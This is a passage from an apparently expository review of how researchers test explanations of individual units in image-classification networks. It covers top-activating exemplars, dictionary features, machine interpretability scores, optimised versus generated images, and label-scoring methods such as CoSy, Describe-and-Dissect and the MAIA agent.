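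They define the impact *I* of a neuron on an image as the average of the two changes, each expressed as a share of the network's total. They then rank the images from the strongest activation to the weakest and ask how much of the impact comes from the top fraction β:

$$TI(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta N} |I(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |I(x_{(i)})|}$$

Here *N* is the number of images and *x₍ᵢ₎* is the image with the *i*th highest activation. If every image had equal impact, the top 10% would account for 10% of the total.

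| Top images included | Number of images | First convolution | Last block of layers | All neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 15 | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 0.2% | 100 | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 25,000 | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly each have more than eight times the impact of a typical image, but together they account for only about a quarter of one percent of the neuron's total impact. Some labelling methods use only those 15. Even the top tenth of the dataset accounts for less than a third of the impact.

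I think these figures somewhat overstate the case against top exemplars. Setting a neuron to zero also removes any steady background activity, which the network may rely on without using it to detect anything. The formula also adds up absolute values, so many tiny changes in both directions can outweigh a few large ones, and a label for what the neuron detects doesn't have to cover every tiny change. Still, the top 100 images would seem an adequate sample only if background activity accounted for most of the impact.

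A neuron's weaker activations can have an entirely different cause from its strongest ones. For neuron 136 in the last block, which Oikarinen and Weng examined, the strongest images show snow and skiing, while somewhat weaker ones show dog-like animals. Someone who saw only the strongest images would label it "skiing" and would not expect it to respond to a dog. Neuron 140 is more consistent, with different types of birds at different levels of activation. The drop in the human experiments could come from units of either kind, and nobody has measured how common each kind is among the units that people judged.

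Oikarinen and Weng propose replacing the single phrase with a weighted list of concepts, chosen to predict the whole range of activations. The list for neuron 136 starts with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. In one test, they replaced a neuron's real activations with the ones its explanation predicted. The weighted lists scored more than three times as high as earlier labels.

### Do features that separate the mixtures do better?

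Researchers call units like neuron 136 polysemantic. A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that networks represent more patterns than they have neurons, so the patterns have to share neurons. If superposition is the main obstacle, people should do better with features learned by a method designed to separate the patterns.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* with 481 recruits, of whom 392 completed the experiments successfully. Their method approximates a layer's activity as a sum of a few patterns with no negative values, called dictionary elements, and treats each element as a unit to test people on. For each of 80 neurons, they took the 300 photographs that activate it most, learned ten elements from the layer's activity on those photographs, and kept the element that was most often the strongest. Half the participants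 did the forced-choice task with neurons, and half with the matching elements. All the references were photographs.

| Experiment | Network | Neurons | Dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II, with matched categories | ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III, with matched categories | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The advantage of dictionary elements was significant in all three experiments, and people found elements from deeper layers easier.

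Experiments II and III use matched categories to address a shortcut that had been available since the first forced-choice study. In one trial of experiment I, participants could find the answer by noticing that the unit did not respond to monkeys, without working out what it did respond to. Colin and colleagues therefore chose weak references from the same categories as the strong ones, so if a unit responded to fish scales, fish would appear on both sides. The gap on ResNet-50 grew from about 5 points to 9, which suggests that the shortcut had hidden part of the difference. After looking through the trials, they judged that the control had only partly worked.

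These experiments provide good evidence that dictionary elements have more coherent top images. They provide very little about the rest of the range. The correct query was again a strongly activating photograph, and the pool of images for each neuron contained its 2,500 strongest and 400 weakest, with nothing in between. An element could score 85% here and do as badly as a neuron at the 95th percentile. Repeating the harder conditions with dictionary elements would settle this, and it seems to me the most useful next experiment.​

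*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), a newer study by the same group, comes closer to testing labels. It measures whether people can predict where a feature will activate in a new image and whether they can name the feature.

### A program that does the same task

Human experiments are expensive. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that compares images. It uses DreamSim, a measure of image similarity adjusted to match human judgments. For each query *q*, the program computes the average similarity *s* to the strong references *E⁺* and subtracts the average similarity to the weak references *E⁻*:

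$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

The probability that it picks the strongly activating query *q⁺* over the weakly activating one *q⁻* is then

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and α is a constant fitted to a small share of the human data. The average of *p* over 20 trials is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score.

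Across individual units, the score has a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also tested whether the score could predict accuracy on new units. In each of two networks, they selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units among those nobody had tested, and gave them to 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones.

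Critics of the original experiments could say that people were matching pictures without understanding the unit. The program reproduces most of the variation in human accuracy by measuring only which pictures look alike, with no hypothesis about what the unit responds to. People may still reason in a more sophisticated way, but the standard task doesn't require it. A high score therefore means that a unit's strongest images resemble each other, and the unit's label could still be wrong.

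The researchers used the program to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. GoogLeNet scored highest for interpretability, and networks that classify images more accurately tended to score lower. The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders on vision models and found no systematic difference between the learned features and the original units. This seems to conflict with the human results on dictionary elements. However, the two studies used different methods to learn their features, and Colin and colleagues argue that their own method suits this kind of activity better than sparse autoencoders do. The program has also been validated only on ordinary units, so it may miss an improvement in the learned features that people would notice.

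Even a network with random weights scored above chance. Its units depended heavily on colour, so the images that activated each unit most strongly had similar colours and were easy to match. The average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then declined as the network became more accurate, perhaps because more complex detectors replaced simple detectors of colours and shapes.

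## Do networks process synthetic images as they process photographs?

Synthetic images can stand in for photographs only if they activate the network's units as photographs with the same content would. Optimised images don't do this in most layers of GoogLeNet. Images from text-to-image models do much better at a network's output, but the hidden units that researchers have tested respond to them somewhat more weakly than to matching photographs.

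### Following an optimised image through the layers

Geirhos and colleagues first altered networks so that a unit's optimised images had nothing to do with its behaviour on photographs, which showed that a complete mismatch is possible. Few people will encounter a network altered in this way, so they then looked for a mismatch in an ordinary one.

Their reasoning was that if an optimised image for "cat" contains what the network uses to recognise cats in photographs, it should activate many of the same units on its way through the layers. They tested this on the optimised images for GoogLeNet's output units. Each output unit stands for one ImageNet class, so there is no doubt about which photographs belong with it. The check works like this:

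1. Run two images through the network and record all the activations in one layer.
2. Rank the activations for each image and compute the correlation between the two rankings (Spearman's correlation). A value of 1 means that the order is identical, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.
3. Do this for pairs of photographs from the same class, for pairs from different classes, and for pairs of one photograph and one optimised image of the same class. Average the results for each type of pair.
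4. Rescale the third average so that 0 means "as different as photographs of different classes" and 1 means "as similar as photographs of the same class".
5. Repeat for every layer.

Step 4 amounts to

$$\text{normalised similarity} = \frac{s_{\text{opt}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

where the three *s* values are the average correlations for the optimised, same-class and different-class pairs. To take made-up numbers, suppose that photographs of cats have a correlation of 0.30 with each other and 0.20 with photographs of other things. An optimised cat that has a correlation of 0.21 with the photographs of cats would then score 0.1.

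The network has 138 layers and sub-layers, and comparing every pair of photographs would have taken about 1,800 years. Geirhos and colleagues therefore picked ten classes at random, made ten optimised images for each, and compared a sample of the pairs. They used only photographs that the network classified correctly.

In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the normalised similarity was close to 0, meaning that an optimised image of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of pizzas or aeroplanes were. The similarity rose in the last third, and two other measures gave the same pattern. Some rise near the end is expected, because the search adjusted each image to activate an output unit and the last layers feed directly into that unit.

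The low scores continue beyond the earliest layers into layers that Olah and colleagues described as responding to parts of objects. A mismatch in the earliest layers alone would be unsurprising, because they respond to edges and colours, and we don't expect an optimised image to have the colours of a photograph. But in the layers that respond to parts of objects, the network should process a good synthetic picture of a cat somewhat like a photograph of one.

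### How much the mismatch proves

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. That is a strong claim to base on one network and its output units, and the way they measured similarity may exaggerate how differently the network processes synthetic and natural images.

The largest layer in the comparison contains 802,816 activations, which is 64 channels at 12,544 positions each. The correlation therefore depends on where in the image each channel is active as well as on which channels are active. Optimised images often repeat the same pattern across the whole image, whereas a photograph usually has one main object, so the correlation could be low even if the same channels are active for both. Photographs of the same class also differ in where the object is, so the scale allows for some of this, but probably not for a pattern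 that fills the image. Averaging each channel over all positions before computing the correlation would show how much of the mismatch remains, and would be closer to how researchers usually measure a channel when they label it.

A reviewer raised another possibility, that optimised images do badly just because they differ from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recalculated the values for same-class and different-class photographs with two other collections. One has ImageNet's classes but is slightly harder for networks, and the other contains only objects from outside those classes. Same-class photographs in these collections still resembled each other much more than optimised images resembled photographs, except in the last few layers.

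This rules out unfamiliar objects as the explanation, but not an unfamiliar style, because both collections consist of photographs and the control compares unfamiliar photographs with each other rather than with familiar ones. Comparing drawings of cats with photographs of cats would be a closer parallel. If the drawings also scored near 0, the low score for optimised images would count much less against them, because people can easily learn what a cat is from a drawing.

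Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the mismatch may be why people predict activations better from photographs than from optimised images. It may well contribute, but the human experiments used channels in hidden layers, and the check didn't cover images optimised for hidden channels. Such an image passes through only the layers below its channel. Running the check on the channels from the human experiments would show whether people do worst on the channels with the largest mismatch.

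### Optimising for similarity

If optimised images are a problem because they activate the wrong units in intermediate layers, one remedy is to make similarity to photographs the goal of the search, as *VITAL* does. For each channel in a few chosen layers, the method separately sorts the activations produced by the image and by a set of reference photographs, then changes the image to reduce the differences between the two lists. Sorting discards the positions, so the object can appear anywhere, but a pattern repeated across the whole image would produce too many high activations to match the photographs.

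ResNet-50 misclassified most of the images that older methods had optimised for its own output units. It assigned the intended class to only 21% of those made with the method of Olah and colleagues and 29% of those made with MACO, compared with 99.9% of those made with *VITAL*. Misclassification is possible because an image can activate the "cat" unit strongly and still activate another output unit more.

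The researchers also plotted the activity in the layer before the output for five breeds of dog. The photographs formed five clusters. The images made with the method of Olah and colleagues bunched together at a single point away from all five, while those from *VITAL* fell in the middle of the cluster for their breed. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that in intermediate layers, MACO's images are closer to photographs of the class than the older method's are, though this improvement is milder.

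These results don't show that the new images are better evidence about a unit, because the search was designed to produce photograph-like activity. Matching the activity that photographs produce can also bring back features that only accompany the one the unit responds to, which optimisation was meant to remove. If a unit responds to birds' beaks and most of its reference photographs contain grass, matching their activity will put grass in the picture. *VITAL* counters this by weighting each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit, so the result depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

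### Generated images at the output of the network

Text-to-image models learn from photographs, so their pictures are much closer to what a network was trained on. Kopf and colleagues test labels using such pictures, so they needed to check whether networks respond to them as they do to photographs. They took four networks trained on ImageNet (ResNet18, DenseNet161, GoogLeNet and the vision transformer ViT-B/16) and chose 50 classes at random for each. They then generated 50 pictures of each class with the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion XL and compared the class's output unit's activations on these pictures with those on photographs.

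The two sets of activations overlapped strongly. In all four networks the median activation was slightly higher for generated pictures, but the difference was within one standard deviation of zero. This is a fairly loose test, since a small shift in the same direction for most classes would pass it. Still, nothing here resembles the mismatch that Geirhos and colleagues found in GoogLeNet, one of the four networks.

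The prompt, which asked for a realistic photo of a close-up of the object, may explain the slightly higher activations. Photographs in ImageNet often show an object that is small or partly hidden, while a close-up fills the frame with it. Kopf and colleagues chose this wording because it gave the pictures most similar to photographs, as measured by CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared form. The average similarity was 0.72 (1 would mean identical), compared with 0.71 for the plainer prompt "photo of" followed by the object.

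The close-up wording increased realism by 0.01, but it also made the images more alike, with an average similarity to each other of 0.89, against 0.84 for the plainer prompt. For a test of recall, the loss of variety may matter more than the gain in realism. A unit that responds only to mugs seen clearly from the side could do very well on 50 close-ups of mugs but miss many mugs in real kitchens.

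### Why the two results are compatible

The most obvious difference is in the images. Image optimisation can exploit any quirk of the network to raise one activation, whereas a text-to-image model could do so only by accident.

The measurements also differ, and this matters even for a single type of image. Suppose that an output unit adds up the activations of two hidden units:

$$y = h_1 + h_2$$

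A photograph of a dog gives *h₁* = 1 and *h₂* = 0, while a synthetic dog gives *h₁* = 0 and *h₂* = 1. The output is 1 for both, although the images share no active hidden unit. The network therefore appears to treat the two images alike if we compare only its outputs, but differently if we compare its hidden layer.

Optimised images might well pass the test that Kopf and colleagues used, since they are optimised to activate their output unit strongly. Generated pictures might do badly on the layer-by-layer check even though they produce normal activations at the output. Agreement at the output is therefore weak evidence about hidden units. Hidden units are usually the ones that need labels, because an output unit already has the name of its class.

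### Matched photographs and generated images in a hidden layer

A direct test for hidden units requires photographs and generated images with the same content. In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) ran such a test on a network that recognises scenes such as kitchens and streets. They measured the 64 units in its last hidden layer. An automatic method had given 25 of these units labels such as "snowy mountain" or "desk".

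For each of 793 photographs, they made two counterparts. Stable Diffusion XL generated one using only a text prompt that named the type of scene and listed the objects annotated in the photograph. An older version of Stable Diffusion produced the other by altering the photograph at a low strength that kept the layout. They later repeated the experiment with a different network, a different set of photographs and a newer generator, FLUX.1.

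The most useful comparison for testing labels uses units whose label matches an object in the photograph. If the network treated the photograph and the synthetic image alike, the photograph would activate such a unit more strongly in about half of the pairs.

| Network and photographs | Counterpart | Pairs in which the photograph activated the unit more |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3, SUN2012 | Generated from text (Stable Diffusion) | 65.7% |
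| InceptionV3, SUN2012 | Altered photograph (Stable Diffusion) | 74.0% |
| InceptionV3, SUN2012 | Photograph with JPEG compression | 47.8% |
| InceptionV3, SUN2012 | Photograph with mild blur | 50.8% |
| InceptionV3, SUN2012 | Photograph with medium blur | 57.1% |
| ResNet50V2, ADE20K | Generated from text (Stable Diffusion) | 71.8% |
| ResNet50V2, ADE20K | Altered photograph (Stable Diffusion) | 53.6% |
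| ResNet50V2, ADE20K | Generated from text (FLUX.1) | 69.2% |
| ResNet50V2, ADE20K | Altered photograph (FLUX.1) | 57.2% |

Images generated from text activated the units less in all three set-ups, by a similar margin. Compression and mild blur had almost no effect on this measure, so a slight loss of image quality can't fully explain the gap, though medium blur reproduced part of it. The comparison leaves out pairs in which either image failed to activate the unit at all, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the table shows.

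The results for the altered photographs were less consistent. They did worse than the text-based images in the first set-up but much better in the other two. Sen Sarma and colleagues noticed distortions in the altered versions of low-resolution photographs, which may explain the poor result in the first set-up.

The two FLUX.1 results are more informative because the same generator made both sets of images. Its altered photographs came much closer to the originals than its images from text did. This suggests that much of the gap comes from the content and composition of the images, rather than from a trace the generator leaves in every image. A prompt can list a desk, a lamp and a telephone, but the generated image may omit one of them or show it at a different size than in the photograph. Sen Sarma and colleagues name differences in style, lighting and composition as a question for later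 work.

Some of their other figures appear to show a much larger difference. Among units that a photograph activated to at least 80% of the unit's maximum, the photograph produced a higher activation than its text-based counterpart in 95.9% of pairs. Each photograph had an average of 0.80 such units, of which only 0.06 remained above the threshold for the text-based image.

These figures exaggerate the difference, because they start from units that were near their peak for one particular photograph. Almost any other image would activate those units less, including a second photograph of the same kind of scene. Compression alone reduced the average from 0.80 to 0.48. The figures lack a baseline comparing two real photographs with the same objects, which same-class photographs provide in the check by Geirhos and colleagues.

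Generated images lowered the average activation of some units but not others. In the first set-up, 42 of the 64 units had a lower average for images generated from text, and 53 had a lower average for altered photographs. With FLUX.1, the numbers were 34 and 31, about half the units, as expected if there were no overall effect. But the units whose label fitted the photograph, which are the ones that matter in a test of labels, still responded less to the FLUX.1 images.

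The distortion a gap of this size would cause in such a test depends on the unit. In the first set-up, activation was higher for the photograph than for the image generated from text by a median of 0.70. One unit labelled "snowy mountain" had a median activation of 6.17 on web pictures that fitted its label and 0 on others, so a loss of 0.70 would hardly matter. For a unit labelled "car", the medians were 1.84 and 0.81, so the same loss would remove about two thirds of the difference. Comparing generated cars with ordinary photographs could then lead researchers to reject a label that is roughly right.

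### Earlier layers and learned features

Sen Sarma and colleagues measured only the last hidden layer. The mismatch for optimised images was worst much earlier in the network, in layers that contain many of the units researchers label. No published study seems to compare diffusion images with content-matched photographs in those layers or in the features of sparse autoencoders. Those features could behave differently from ordinary units, because an autoencoder trained on photographs may be less accurate on the activity that generated images produce.

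The check by Geirhos and colleagues could cover the earlier layers with little change, because generated images of a class could replace the optimised ones. Same-class photographs would supply the baseline missing from the 2026 study. The check would also need to report results for each unit, since a layer can look normal on average while the unit whose label is in question responds differently to generated images than to photographs.

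## How are explanations of vision units tested with generated images?

A text-to-image model can generate images for almost any short phrase, so researchers can use one to test labels for which nobody has collected photographs. Kopf and colleagues built the CoSy method to do this.

### How CoSy scores a label

The procedure has three steps:

1. Put the label into a prompt, such as "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the label, and have a text-to-image model generate 50 images.
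2. Run these images and a control set of photographs through the network, and record the unit's activation on each one.
3. Compare the two sets of activations.

The control photographs come from the validation set of the dataset that the network learned from, usually ImageNet. Kopf and colleagues compare the activations with two scores. The first is the AUC. If *A₀* is the set of *n* control activations and *A₁* the set of *m* activations on generated images, then

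$$\Psi_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{nm} \sum_{a \in A_0} \sum_{b \in A_1} \mathbf{1}[a < b]$$

where the last term is 1 if the generated image activates the unit more than the photograph does, and 0 otherwise. The second score is the mean activation difference, or MAD. It is the gap between the two averages, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations:

$$\Psi_{\text{MAD}} = \frac{\bar{b} - \bar{a}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{a \in A_0}(a - \bar{a})^2}}$$

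Suppose four control photographs give activations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and three generated images give 0.3, 0.8 and 1.0. Pairing each generated image with each photograph makes 12 pairs. The generated image has the higher activation in 9 of them (two for the image at 0.3, three for the one at 0.8 and four for the one at 1.0), so the AUC is 9/12, or 0.75. The generated images average 0.7, and the photographs average 0.4 with a standard deviation of about 0.356. The MAD is therefore 0.3/0.356, or about 0.84.

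The AUC depends only on the order of the activations, while the MAD depends on their size. If the strongest generated image had an activation of 10 instead of 1, the AUC would stay at 0.75 but the MAD would rise to about 9.3.

High AUCs are easy to overrate. An AUC of 0.95 means that a generated image activates the unit more than 95% of the control photographs do, on average. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs as controls, about 2,500 would still activate the unit more. If the label names one ImageNet class, only 50 of the photographs belong to that class, so nearly all of those 2,500 belong to other classes.

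CoSy is mainly a test of recall, so it tends to accept labels that are too narrow, such as "dog" for a unit that responds to all pets. Whether it rejects labels that are too broad depends on which pictures the generator produces. Kopf and colleagues generated pictures of "pug", "ladybug" and every broader category up to "entity", and found no sign that broader categories gave more varied pictures. If the 50 pictures of "animal" mostly show dogs and cats, that label will also score well for the pet unit.

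### True labels and random labels

A useful score should be high for a correct label and near chance for an arbitrary one. Kopf and colleagues checked this on 50 output units from each of four networks, using the true class name and a randomly chosen one as labels.

| Network | AUC, true label | AUC, random label | MAD, true label | MAD, random label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 6.46 | −0.11 |
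| DenseNet161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 7.11 | −0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 7.74 | −0.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 13.12 | 0.09 |

The separation is nearly perfect. For six classes in ResNet18, the AUC averaged 0.998 and barely changed across ten random seeds for the image generator.

This check is easy to pass, though, because a random class name is usually far from correct, like "submarine" for a unit that detects goldfish. Labelling methods often make smaller mistakes, and the check doesn't show whether CoSy can distinguish "goldfish" from "orange fish".

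Some of the control photographs may also fit the label, which lowers the best possible score. If a tenth of them show dogs, a perfect dog detector would respond to those about as strongly as to the generated dogs, so its AUC would be around 0.95 instead of 1. For a single ImageNet class the effect is negligible, and repeating the check without the true class gave almost the same results.

### Which labelling methods do well?

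Kopf and colleagues then used CoSy to compare three methods for labelling hidden units. MILAN uses a captioning model, trained on human descriptions, to describe the image regions that activate a unit most. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to pick the closest match from a long list of words. INVERT picks the label with the highest AUC on a set of labelled photographs. The comparison covered 50 units from the second-to-last layer of each network. The table gives the average AUC, with the MAD in brackets.

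| Network | Training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 0.61 (0.69) | 0.93 (3.85) | 0.93 (3.23) |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.44 (−0.08) | 0.95 (4.98) | 0.96 (4.62) |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.53 (0.12) | 0.78 (1.29) | 0.89 (1.67) |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | ImageNet | 0.59 (0.37) | 0.95 (4.59) | 0.73 (2.70) |
| DenseNet161 | Places365 | 0.56 (0.44) | 0.82 (2.52) | 0.85 (2.21) |
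| ResNet50 | Places365 | 0.65 (1.11) | 0.92 (3.73) | 0.94 (3.54) |

MILAN's labels scored little better than random class names had on output units. INVERT and CLIP-Dissect are much closer to each other, and which one scores higher depends on the measure. INVERT has the higher AUC in four of the six networks, but this measure favors it because it chooses its labels by AUC. CLIP-Dissect has the higher MAD in every network except ViT-B/16.

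All methods did worse in the lower layers of ResNet18, and the decline was clearer in the MAD than in the AUC. MILAN stayed close to chance, as did a fourth method, FALCON, which finds captions that match the most activating parts of images. Kopf and colleagues examined some second-layer units whose feature visualizations showed simple patterns, and found that the methods generally gave them labels for more complex things. A method whose vocabulary is mostly object names has few suitable labels for edges or textures.

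### Synthetic images against natural controls

CoSy uses synthetic images for the inputs that fit the label and photographs for the controls. The two sets differ in origin as well as content, so a unit might respond to whether an image is synthetic.

A small shift in the unit's response to all generated images would be enough to change the score. In the worked example, if the unit's activation were 0.25 lower on every generated image, the three activations would be 0.05, 0.55 and 0.75. The AUC would drop from 0.75 to 0.5, making a decent label look worthless. If the activation were 0.25 higher instead, the AUC would rise to 0.92.

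The random-label check uses synthetic images that don't match the unit's true label. If output units responded strongly to anything synthetic, random labels would score well above 0.5, but they don't. Their average MAD stays within 0.19 of zero, while true labels score between 6 and 13. This provides some reassurance that, at the output, a general response to synthetic images is too small to make a wrong label look right.

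The check is weaker evidence about individual units. The random-label AUCs have standard deviations above 0.2 across units, so some units could respond more to synthetic images and others less without this showing in the averages. The spread doesn't show that such units exist, because a random label can also score high or low for reasons unrelated to the images being synthetic. For example, pictures of lions can activate a tiger unit.

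More seriously, the check covers only output units, whereas the benchmark concerns hidden ones. Testing each hidden unit with random labels would be simple and would give each unit its own baseline. But this would miss the gap that Sen Sarma and colleagues found for images whose content fits a hidden unit's label, because images generated from random labels seldom have that content.

That gap makes CoSy score explanations of hidden units too low. INVERT makes the effect easy to measure because it already calculates an AUC for its labels on photographs. If the same labels on the same units score much lower with generated images, the images are probably the cause.

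The confound matters less for the ranking of the methods, because all three are tested with the same generator and controls. MILAN's deficit is far too large to come from a small general response. The AUCs of INVERT and CLIP-Dissect on ResNet50 differ by 0.01, so their order there means very little.

### When the generator can't draw the label

MILAN's labels include "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing". With the first label, the standard prompt is a request for a realistic close-up photo of white areas. It's unclear what that photo should show, and a generator might produce a snowfield or a blank wall. If the unit responds to white patches on otherwise dark objects, neither picture will activate it much, and the correct label will get a low score.

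Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that such labels probably account for much of MILAN's poor result. They argue that the difficulty also counts against the labels, since an explanation should be understandable to people. That is fair for "nothing" and "similar patterns", which a person couldn't apply to a photograph either, but less convincing for "white areas", which anyone can point to in a photograph. A label can therefore score higher on CoSy for being easy to draw, as well as for being easy to understand.

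This bias is strongest where the labels are least like the names of objects, including in the early layers, but it can't explain the whole decline there. INVERT chooses among the dataset's own labels, and the generator seems to draw ImageNet classes well, judging by the scores of 0.98 or more for their true labels at the output. INVERT's lower scores in the lower layers are therefore more likely due to labels that don't fit the units. For MILAN, a low score alone doesn't show whether the label or the picture is bad.

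Checking the pictures before measuring any activations could distinguish a wrong label from faulty pictures. If people, or a model that can describe images, agree that the pictures show white areas and the unit still doesn't respond, the result is evidence against the label. If they can't see what the pictures are meant to show, the test has failed and the score should be discarded.

### Near misses as controls

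*LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* changes the controls. Its test generates both the images that fit the label and the ones that don't, and takes the second group from the label's closest relatives. Pictures of a Pembroke corgi, for example, serve as controls for the label "golden retriever". The test works like this:

1. A language model names a broader category for the label, such as "dog", and then five siblings, which are other members of that category.
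2. For each sibling, the language model writes two pairs of captions. One caption in each pair describes a scene with the labelled concept but not the sibling, and the other describes the reverse.
3. A text-to-image model makes five images from each caption, which gives 50 images that fit the label and 50 near misses.
4. The score is the AUC, with the near misses as the comparison set.

The number means something different from CoSy's AUC. If a unit responds equally to all dogs but is labeled "golden retriever", the label might score 0.95 against random photographs, because most contain no dog, but it should score only about 0.5 against other breeds. Near-miss controls can therefore expose labels that are too narrow, which CoSy tends to accept.

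The proposed label for one unit in a CLIP network was "nfl team merchandise". It scored 0.984 against siblings that included tennis team merchandise, so the two sets of pictures contained similar clothes and logos. This supports the label much more strongly than the same score against random photographs would, because it rules out sports clothing in general as the explanation.

Generating both sets of images also removes much of the confound in CoSy. If a unit responds a little less to all synthetic images, its activations fall for both sets and their order stays the same. The correction isn't perfect, because the generator may draw goldfish better than carp. If it can't draw the label at all, the unit will respond similarly to both sets and the score will still be near chance, so the label "white areas" remains a problem.

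The test also relies on a language model to choose good siblings, and *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* describes two common failures. When asked for the category that contains "red sedans", the model tends to answer "cars" instead of sedans of a particular colour. This produces siblings that are less similar to red sedans, so the label gets an easier test than intended. For "lines", the model correctly gives "shapes" as the category but may offer "rectangles" as a sibling. Rectangles are made of lines, so a unit that detects lines would lose points for responding to them. The researchers put worked examples in the prompt to reduce both failures.

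A test with near misses also covers only concepts similar to the label. If the golden retriever unit also responds to school buses, testing it with images of similar breeds won't reveal that.

### Choosing among candidate labels

Generated images can also help to find a label in the first place. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, describe a method called Describe-and-Dissect that uses them to choose between candidates. A captioning model describes the photographs and cropped details that activate a unit most, and GPT-3.5 condenses the captions into five candidate labels. Stable Diffusion then makes ten images for each candidate, and the method ranks all 50 by how strongly they activate the unit. The score of candidate *j* is

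$$\text{score}_j = (N - \text{rank}_j) \cdot E_j$$

Here *N* is the number of candidates. To find rank *j*, the method takes each candidate's five most activating images, averages the squares of their places in the ranking, and sorts the candidates from lowest average to highest. The last term, *E_j*, is the average CLIP similarity between the candidate's generated images and the photographs that activate the unit most.

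The ranking compares generated images only with each other, so it avoids the mismatch between synthetic images and natural controls. Bai and colleagues say that new images help distinguish a concept the unit detects from one that only appears alongside it in the data. The similarity term partly counteracts this, since the candidate "dogs on grass" gets a bonus if a dog detector's strongest photographs happen to show grass.

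The selection step brought a small improvement. In a test on ResNet-50, people rated the labels of 200 units on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Layer | First candidate | Candidate chosen with generated images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.54 | 3.54 |
| 2 | 3.77 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 4.24 |
| 4 | 4.02 | 4.13 |
| All | 3.84 | 3.97 |

Bai and colleagues suggest that layer 1 shows no gain because its candidates are so similar that choosing among them makes little difference. Another reason could be that the generator produces simple patterns poorly.

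The ratings may not capture what the generated images contributed. In the study's main rating task, people judged each label by the ten images that activate the unit most. If they did the same here, they would prefer a label that describes those images well, even when the generated images had correctly counted against it. For example, a rater who sees ten furry dog faces has no reason to prefer "fur" to "dog faces".

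### Agents that run their own experiments

Describe-and-Dissect uses generated images once, at the end. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) presents MAIA, a system that can use them repeatedly. MAIA prompts GPT-4V to describe a unit using a set of tools. GPT-4V can look up the 15 photographs that activate the unit most, generate images from prompts, edit existing images and measure the unit's activation on any of them. It writes short programs that combine these tools and revises its hypothesis based on the results.

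For a unit that seemed to respond to bow ties, MAIA tested images of a pet and a child wearing bow ties. In another experiment, it added antelope horns to an image of a horse, a combination that hardly any dataset would contain. An edited image is also a closer control than a picture of a sibling concept, because everything except the edited part should stay the same.

Rott Shaham and colleagues scored and compared labels from MAIA, MILAN and human experts who used the same tools as MAIA. For each label, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the unit and seven for unrelated images. The prompts for a unit's three labels formed a pool of 42. A second copy of GPT-4 was then given one label at a time and picked the seven prompts that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it least. DALL-E 3 generated the images.

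The shared pool can catch incomplete labels. Suppose a unit responds to both trains and dogs, but one method labels it "trains". If another method detected the response to dogs, the pool contains prompts about dogs, and these may be among the seven that should not activate the unit if the "trains" label is correct. When they do activate it, the label's score falls. This works only if at least one method detected the response to dogs.

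MAIA's labels predicted activations better than MILAN's in all three networks, and often about as well as the experts' labels. Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 artificial units that respond to known concepts, so the correct label was certain. Human judges preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons, and to the experts' in 53%.

MAIA did worse with only dataset photographs or only generated images than with both. It did best when it started from photographs and then tested its ideas on synthetic images. Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3 as MAIA's image generator improved the labels further, and the researchers conclude that the quality of its tools limits the agent. Another possible reason for the improvement is that DALL-E 3 also generated the images used for scoring, so MAIA had already experimented with the same kind of image as the test used.

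A separate experiment by Rott Shaham and colleagues shows more directly what photographs alone can miss. They used a dataset of four dog breeds in which each breed appears mainly with one type of background in the training data, but with different backgrounds in the test data. A unit's top training images therefore can't show whether it responds to the dog or to the background. MAIA ran experiments on 50 units and kept the 22 that seemed to respond to a breed wherever the dog was. A classifier retrained on those 22 units reached 83.7% accuracy on the test data, compared with 73.1% for the original network and 78.6% for a classifier that used units selected with MILAN's labels. This was a favourable setting because the dataset itself consists of generated images, so the network had already learned from synthetic pictures.

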